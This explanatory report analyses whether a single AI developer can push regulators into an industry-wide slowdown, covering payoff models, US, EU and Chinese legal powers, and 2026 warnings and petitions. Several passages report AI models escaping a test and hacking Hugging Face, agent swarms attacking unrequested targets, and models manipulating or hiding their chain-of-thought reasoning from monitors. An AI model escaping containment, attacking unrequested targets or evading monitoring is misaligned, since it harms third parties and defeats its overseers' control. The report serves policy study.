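# Can one AI developer provoke regulators into imposing an industry-wide slowdown?

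## How one company's act could become a rule for all

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Several leaders of these companies think that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. They keep building anyway because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. A government could in principle remove that problem by slowing them all at once, so a worried company has a reason to try to make a government act.

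In this report, a slowdown means slower improvement in the most capable models, or a full stop. The companies mostly speak of "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the word to mean building AI at a balanced rate, so that safety work has time to keep up, and he excludes a halt to training.

There are four broad ways a developer could prompt regulators to slow the whole industry. It can warn publicly that the technology is dangerous or moving too fast. It can ask lawmakers or agencies for particular rules that would apply to itself and its rivals. It can publish evidence of dangerous things its models can do or have done. Or it can release a model that alarms officials into responding, whether or not the company meant to alarm them.

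In the United States, the relevant officials work in the White House, Congress, state legislatures and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department administers export controls and runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, against the largest developers. In China, the Cyberspace Administration vets AI services before they open to the public, and the Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports.

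### Why a company might want a rule that binds it too

The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign payoffs to the AI version to criticise it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable humans across all cognitive tasks.) The "no rule" column below shows their payoffs, with company A's first and company B's second. The other two columns subtract a penalty of 3 from the payoff of any company that races while a rule forbids it.

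| | No rule | Penalty on both | Penalty on A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A slows, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A races, B slows | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Where self-interest leads | Both race | Both slow | A slows, B races |

Without a rule, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping an earlier safety guarantee. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company as seeing little sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors pressed ahead.

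If both companies face a penalty for racing, slowing becomes the better choice for each. If B slows, A earns 3 by slowing and 1 by racing. If B races, A earns 0 by slowing and −1 by racing. Both companies therefore slow and earn 3, and neither pays the penalty. This is why a company can sincerely want a law that would penalize it for racing, since the law would also penalize its rival.

The penalty has to be large enough, though. Below 1, racing still pays whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, a company does best to copy its rival, so each will slow only if it trusts the other to slow. Above 2, slowing is the better choice in every case. What counts is the penalty a company expects: a fine of 8 that a regulator manages to impose one time in ten is worth 0.8, and both companies race as before. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the ordering of their numbers to matter, so these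 thresholds illustrate the logic and estimate nothing.)

This argument assumes that two racing companies end up worse off than two slow ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 points a round, while two who both choose the safe one earn 1. On these payoffs alone, the game is what game theorists call a deadlock, and the players have no use for a common rule. It becomes a dilemma only because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, a safe pair expect 59 points each, while an unsafe pair expect 68 multiplied by the chance of keeping them, so racing is worse for both once the risk passes about 13 percent. An executive who puts the danger near zero will oppose a slowdown for ordinary commercial reasons.

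If the danger is high enough, the two sides no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model of two sides racing to build superintelligence. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W, but with probability p the winner loses control of its AI and everyone gets −D. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A side that breaks a mutual pause expects (1 − p)W − pD, which is a gain only when p is less than W / (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The threshold rises with W, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that a decision-maker who expects AI to cure ageing may value winning very highly.

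Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model where companies react to each other over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. It does so without government involvement and out of concern only for its own losses. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, and the firms could settle into either. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

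So the help a company needs from government depends on how dangerous the race is. When the risk is moderate, government needs to penalize companies that don't hold back. An inspector who can assure each company that the others are holding back may be enough when the risk is higher.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more competitors, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Past a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and racing at least gives them a chance to win. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that companies may back industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve this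 pressure, and that their support need not be purely public-spirited. One result of the model weakens the case for a rule, because if a single firm can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow somewhat too. In the payoff table, by contrast, a company that slows alone gets 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the table's payoffs. Writing mainly about states, they argue that the winner also faces the catastrophic risks of racing, that winning may not bring dominance, and that a player who races makes its opponent more likely to race. These are good reasons to doubt that racing is rational, but weaker evidence that companies will stop, because a company under pressure from investors acts on the payoffs it believes in.

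### A rule for all, an order to one, a promise by several

Reports that a government has "stepped in" on AI can refer to three quite different outcomes.

A binding rule, meaning a legal requirement with penalties, produces an industry-wide slowdown only if it covers the competing developers and lowers the rate of progress. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules that Amodei describes as transparency legislation. These laws cover many companies, but a duty to disclose does not limit how fast a company trains its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would aim to meet both conditions, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without restraint) and a separate provision for pacing.

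Even a real slowdown may not make AI safer. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, cutting each firm's resources always delays AGI. But when there are few firms, it can also raise the chance that AGI, once it arrives, leads to catastrophe, because the firms reduce their safety work as well as their speed.

A targeted order restricts one named company or model and leaves its competitors free. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). If such an order is strict enough to slow its target, the result is the one in the last column of the payoff table, where Company A is forced to slow, B races on, and the payoffs are 0 for A and 4 for B. This is the worst result for a company that hoped to move the industry from 2 each to 3 each, and it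 leaves the company worse off than if it had said nothing.

Companies could also make a voluntary agreement, which any of them may drop. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord on safety controls and auditing at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also asked the companies to work together voluntarily on pacing. An agreement without penalties does not change the payoffs, so each signatory still gains by breaking its word if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the agreement might hold so long as each company can check on the others. An agreement among rivals to slow down also runs into antitrust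 law, which is one reason Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support.

### The six links

Between a company's act and an industry-wide slowdown lie six steps, and an attempt fails if any of them fails.

1. Officials notice. Companies run their newest models internally before the public sees them, and a finding on page 140 of a technical report may never reach anyone with authority.

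2. They believe the danger is real. Here the company's own interest gets in the way. When Amodei asked for government power to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that he wanted to lock in Anthropic's dominance or was using fear as marketing. They came: the subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* has his doomsday fears "conveniently crush his competition". A warning is more persuasive when an insincere company could not afford to give it.

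3. They conclude that slowing down is the remedy. An official can accept every word of the warning and decide on better cyber defences, or on more speed. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted. Some people who favour racing also argue that safety research needs the most advanced models to study, in which case a slowdown would delay the cure along with the disease.

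4. They have the legal power. Willing officials may find that no statute lets them limit training or block a release, and a legislature may take years to pass one. In June 2026 Amodei's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, by Axios' account.

5. The rule covers competitors. A national law may not reach a foreign developer, and a rule on companies does little about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Chinese open-weight models as a main obstacle for this reason.

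6. It lasts. Courts strike rules down, new governments repeal them, and officials change their minds once the alarm fades or the company meets their demands. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's two models on 30 June, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported, 18 days after the order.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the six links hold with probabilities of 90, 70, 40, 50, 50 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier links have held. The chance that all six hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or just under 4 percent, even though only one link has a chance below 50 percent. Six links at 80 percent each would still give only 26 percent. A company's effort would also matter more at some links than at others. Making certain that officials notice would raise the total only to 4.2 percent,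 while doubling the chance that they see slowing as the remedy would double the total.

The links are not independent, however, so estimating each one separately and multiplying would be a mistake. A visible disaster could bring attention, belief, new legislation and foreign cooperation all at once. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a favorable political climate, and that each of six links independently has a 90 percent chance of holding in that climate and a 50 percent chance otherwise. Each link then holds 58 percent of the time on average, and multiplying six such averages gives about 4 percent. The actual chance that all six hold is about 12 percent, nearly all of it from the favorable climate.

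The links can also undermine each other. Officials who lack a general power over AI may use a narrow one they already have, such as export controls, and apply it only to the company that provoked them, so that a failure at the fourth link causes a failure at the fifth. The second and third links may conflict because the best evidence that a model is dangerous is usually evidence that it is powerful, and an official who believes it is powerful has a new reason to fear that China will build such a model first.

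## Government powers that could slow every developer

No US law in force in December 2026 clearly lets an official order every frontier developer to train its models more slowly. The fastest federal powers apply to one company at a time and mostly control who may use a finished model. State laws cover all the large developers but mainly require them to provide documents. The European Union has the strongest general law, but it controls what companies offer in Europe and gives officials no direct authority over a training run in Texas.

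| Power | Who can use it | How fast | Against whom | Training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | US Commerce Department | Same day | One named company | Foreigners' access, including the company's own foreign staff |
| Export-control rule | US Commerce Department | Days to months | Every exporter of the listed item | Exports of chips or model weights |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | US president | Days | Any company the order names | Untested; might redirect computing power |
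| Defense Production Act, Title VII | US president | Weeks | All developers | Reports on training, no limits |
| Emergency economic powers | US president | Days | Dealings with foreigners | Poor fit for either |
| CAISI testing | US Commerce Department, if the company agrees | Up to 30 days before release | Developers that take part | Release |
| California and New York laws | State attorneys general | After a violation | Large developers | Disclosure, no limits |
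| EU AI Act | European Commission | Usually months | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Release in the EU, with some duties during development |
| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration | Before launch | Services open to the public in mainland China | Release |
| A new federal statute | Congress | Months to years | Whomever it covers | Either |

### Orders that take effect at once

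The quickest US instrument is an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls, can send to tell a single company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a regulation normally needs (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before its June 2026 order against Anthropic. That order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

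Whether such a letter is lawful depends on what counts as an export. The regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit the description of controlled technology well. But ordinary users never receive the weights, only answers to their prompts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether giving them answers releases the technology, because BIS has said that potential access is not a release and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

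The government could reply that foreign rivals use a model's answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay argues that the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access into an export. It points out that the regulations let a company give a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify.

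Even a lawful export control would not limit how much computing power a company uses for training. It could slow research only indirectly, by cutting off foreign employees' access to their own company's models. Commerce could send the same letter to every American developer on the same day. This is probably the nearest thing to an overnight, industry-wide measure available under current law, but American staff could still train the next model.

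A general export rule has the same weakness. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). A company that kept its weights in the United States could still train as fast as it liked. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

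The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the government more control over a company's operations. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. The first, which agencies use regularly, puts government orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. The second lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and force companies to accept contracts. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper in the 1950s. Read literally, the same words might let a president ration computing power, leaving less of it for training.

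Using the Defense Production Act to order companies to produce less would require a bold reading of the law. Presidents have barely used its allocation power since the Korean War, and the Supreme Court distrusts claims of sweeping power based on vague wording. The Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason. Congress also wrote the Act to increase industrial production, so an order to reduce it would contradict the Act's purpose.

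Title VII of the Act lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report on their training runs and safety tests. The order covered training across the industry but only required reporting, and President Trump revoked it in 2025.

The Act is also about to lapse. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Congress has so far extended them only to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed the extension in early September as part of a stopgap funding law, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a bill that would add five years.

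Emergency economic powers look even weaker. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, but it exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, think courts would reject the Act as a basis for making American companies submit their models for review.

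### Rules that cover many companies

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examines models only when developers agree. An executive order of 2 June 2026 tried to make these voluntary examinations routine. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing. The White House then declined to publish the evaluation framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

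In practice, companies may not feel free to refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the June letter to Anthropic turned the voluntary scheme into licensing by threat. Two weeks after that letter, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July. A system like this can reach every American developer without a new law, because they all know the effect a letter can have.

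Delaying releases doesn't slow progress much, though. If every new model had to wait 30 days before release, the public would get each one a month late, but the interval between models would stay the same, so public AI would improve as fast as before. Work inside the companies wouldn't have to wait.

State laws bind all the large developers because none of them can ignore California. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois will also require independent audits from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the framework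 it published. A company that included a limit on its development speed in its framework would therefore make that limit enforceable against itself, but not against its competitors.

The EU AI Act gives regulators stronger powers, which the European Commission has been able to use against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the steps. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself, with outside experts and access to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion.

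These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They also affect development, since companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

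Still, the Commission is unlikely to act quickly. It calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice", and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. A developer could also comply with a withdrawal order by leaving Europe and continuing to train its models elsewhere. Losing European customers would hurt, so the threat of an order gives the Commission bargaining power, and it can make a company's promises legally binding. But any promise about training speed would bind only the company that made it.

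China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration before a company launches a service that could influence public opinion. They exempt research that isn't offered to the public, so formally they too apply at release. But the Communist Party can pressure Chinese companies without citing a rule, so its willingness to slow them matters more than its legal powers.

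### Why a US slowdown probably needs a new statute

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, identified export controls, the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers as the most promising existing tools, but judged that thorough oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation". The two years since have strengthened that judgment, as the government has used one of these powers on a model and another on developers' reporting without limiting training in either case.

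Unlike the existing powers, a new statute could define which developers it covers, give an agency authority over training itself, and set a penalty large enough to change the choice in the payoff table. Congress had some narrower proposals to consider, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) described in July.

A president might get a slowdown without clear legal authority, because a company may comply with a doubtful order rather than fight the government in court. Rozenshtein quotes the former military appeals judge James Baker's observation that potential authority can be "sufficient leverage". But for a developer that wants its rivals slowed, such pressure is a poor substitute for law. The developer cannot see what its rivals have agreed to, a new president can drop the policy, and the current one can be lenient with favoured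 companies.

Voluntary cooperation may make a statute less likely. Ball and Frazier recommend voluntary testing to companies partly because it could keep a mandatory system "off the table". That is a drawback for a developer that wants a binding rule.

### How much delay a partial rule buys

Even a good US statute would not cover every developer. Suppose the covered developers lead the uncovered ones by six months, and a rule halves the covered developers' speed. If progress is counted in months of work at full speed, then after *t* months the covered developers are at 6 + *t*/2 and the uncovered ones are at *t*. Both reach 12 after twelve months. Without the rule, the covered developers would have reached 12 after six months, so the rule has delayed the most advanced AI by six months. From then on the uncovered developers lead, working at full speed, so the delay stays at six months.

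However strict the rule, the full delay equals the covered developers' lead over the others, and that lead is gone by the time the full delay has arrived. If the lead is six months and the covered developers stop completely, the others catch up in six months and the delay is six months. If the covered developers slow by only 10 percent, the same delay takes five years to build up. The full delay is also the same if AI progress is accelerating, as long as the uncovered developers are following the same path six months behind.

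This assumes the followers don't depend on the leaders. If the followers copy from the leaders or need chips that the United States controls, they slow down too. If researchers and investors move from covered companies to uncovered ones, the followers speed up. The next table keeps the six-month lead and the halved speed, and changes only the followers' speed, shown as a share of their normal speed.

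| Followers' speed | They catch up after | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 60% | 60 months | 30 months |
| 50% | Never | Grows by 6 months every year |

Slowing the followers by a quarter doubles the delay. If the rule slows the followers as much as it slows the leaders, the leaders keep their lead and the delay grows for as long as the rule lasts.

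There is some reason to think that Chinese developers depend on American ones. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent called distillation by Chinese companies "unacceptable" and spoke of sanctions. Anthropic has made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others. Both accusers have an interest in making the charge, and neither accusation shows how much of China's progress comes from copying. Copying can help Chinese developers catch up with American ones, but it can't put them ahead.

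The size of the American lead over China depends on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If Chinese developers kept up full speed, a rule that covered only American companies would delay AI progress by about that long.

Open-weight models are especially hard to regulate. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, in the first months of 2026. But a follower whose rivals had stopped would still need to gain those 8 points to catch up. That would take almost seven months at 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds the frontier has advanced since September 2024.

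Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A percentage gap in scores doesn't translate into a lead in months. All these figures also compare only released models, so an American developer with a much stronger model in-house would have a longer lead than they show.

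### The objection that China will not pause

Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still make this objection, on the grounds that losing the lead would be worse.

If American companies slowed to half speed and nothing slowed Chinese companies, China would erase a seven-month American lead in fourteen months. But the United States could slow down for a shorter time and stay ahead. A complete halt of three months would leave a four-month lead. The question is then how much of the lead to give up, and for what purpose.

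Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that it is foolish to give up lasting safety for a lead that soon disappears. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good argument against racing for dominance, but it also weakens the case for the US slowing down alone, because if leads are short, an American rule can cause only a short delay. Both points favor measures that slow China as well.

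Chip controls are the measure most clearly within the US government's power. The United States requires licences for sending advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries in other countries, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. If a chip shortage slows Chinese developers to three-quarters of their normal speed, the delay in the table rises from six months to twelve.

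Policy has not consistently aimed at that. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200, and began judging applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Anyone who proposes an American slowdown needs a position on such sales, because every chip that helps a Chinese developer train faster shortens the time the slowdown can last. But tighter controls give Beijing a reason to see a proposal for mutual restraint as a way of keeping China behind.

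At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments discussed keeping powerful AI models away from criminals and other non-state groups, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. That falls well short of an agreement to train more slowly. The Center for American Progress proposed that they go further at talks planned for September, starting with an emergency channel and a shared definition of a genuine security threat. It argued that the two sides could cooperate out of common fear, even without trusting each other, because an AI system outside anyone's control could threaten the Communist Party's rule too.

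Before those talks, Chinese state television said Washington should first show that its rules bind American companies, and it named Anthropic. This may have been a debating point. If Beijing meant it, Bessent's reasoning is partly backwards, because a binding American rule would help bring China in. The Center for American Progress noted that, as of September, American models faced more restrictions in the United States than Chinese open-weight models did.

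Any agreement would also need a way for each side to verify what the other was doing. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips were being used for, because the same machines can train a model or answer customers' questions. Better training methods, which let a developer get more from the same chips, can't be detected from outside.

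But inspection does not have to be perfect. If both sides agree to run at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month on the other for every month it goes undetected. If inspectors took four months to catch the cheating, the cheater would gain two months, which a country with a seven-month lead could absorb. Two countries that were level would have much less room for error, so the agreement would need faster and more intrusive inspection as the American lead shrank.

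## Public warnings

A public warning is the simplest way for a company to try to get a government to act, since a chief executive can publish an essay without anyone's permission. It can work by drawing press coverage, protecting officials politically, or changing what rivals expect of each other.

Reporters and lawmakers seldom hear the head of a leading company say that its own products are improving too fast, so such a statement gets attention that a warning from one of the industry's many critics would not. It also helps officials who already want to restrict AI. They can expect to be accused of destroying jobs and helping China, and can answer that the companies themselves asked for restraint. That answer is weak if only one company has spoken up and its rivals deny the danger.

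The effect of a warning on rivals depends on the payoffs. Without a rule, company A in the earlier payoff table gets a higher payoff from racing, whatever probability *q* it assigns to company B slowing, so nothing B says about its intentions will change A's choice. If a law imposes a penalty of 1.5 on racing, A expects 3*q* from slowing and 2.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing has the higher payoff once *q* is above one half. A statement from B that raises *q* from 40 to 60 percent is then enough to make A slow. A warning can therefore help rivals coordinate when a law or a shared fear of disaster has already made mutual restraint attractive, but it can't replace either one.

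### Earlier appeals, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

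The US government did respond that year. In July, seven companies made voluntary promises at the White House, including outside testing before release, and in October President Biden signed the order that made developers report on their training runs. Neither measure limited how fast anyone could train models. Even these measures may not have been due entirely to the letters, because ChatGPT had just made AI a political subject.

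In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be built safely. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The United States did not enact such a prohibition.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares slowing down to study them with investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* argues nearly the opposite, that the best time to intervene was before the companies had billions of dollars at stake in a race. Both could be right, because an early slowdown is easier to impose but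 teaches researchers less.

### The July petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The statement cited competitive pressure on every company and country as the reason they didn't simply stop.

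The petition had 1,134 signatures late on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (Akrolsmir, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (Le360, 2026) gives the total as 1,273 on 30 July, and the software developer Simon Willison gave it as 1,324 at the start of August. About 86 percent of the people on the list in August had therefore signed by the end of the first day. The petition seems to have revealed existing agreement more than it persuaded new people.

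That revelation had some value. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and the chief scientist of Meta, whose companies compete fiercely. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. But most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Some of the rest may have disagreed, and others may not have heard of the letter in time.

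The petition's wording helped attract signatures. As thezvi explains, someone could sign without believing that it was already time to slow down, and without accepting any particular account of what might go wrong. The petition used the word "pacing", which has fewer negative associations than "pause", and it did not mention extinction.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to this vagueness. In comments that thezvi quotes, he argued that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of secure systems, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Officials who hear a warning about breakouts will reasonably fund better computer security. The case for slowing the whole industry rests much more on the danger of replacement, which the petition left out.

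### The September warnings

The state lawmakers published their appeal for voluntary pacing, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), on 3 September. They wanted the companies to immediately negotiate an agreement that outsiders could verify. The petition had asked government to help the companies, but the lawmakers asked the companies to act first. They still wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

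Three days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a long essay. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that internal results gave him a strong expectation that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He did not think any company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment here means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.)

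Pachocki's evidence on monitoring is the most specific part of his warning. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI avoids training that reasoning directly, so that a model has less incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

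Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until there were shared safety standards, and he wanted those standards to become widely mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. The best reason he saw for moving quickly was that defenders will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI. OpenAI's own position, as he described it, was a prisoner's dilemma. He did not think greatly accelerating the field was the right collective choice, but he acknowledged that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

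On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and was leaving the industry, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Parekh (2026) relayed in *AI*. Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him in public and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, Axios reported. His warning was much stronger than the company's official statements. Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, also thought the company was trying its best.

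Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In an earlier essay he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. He now gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

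His plan has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.
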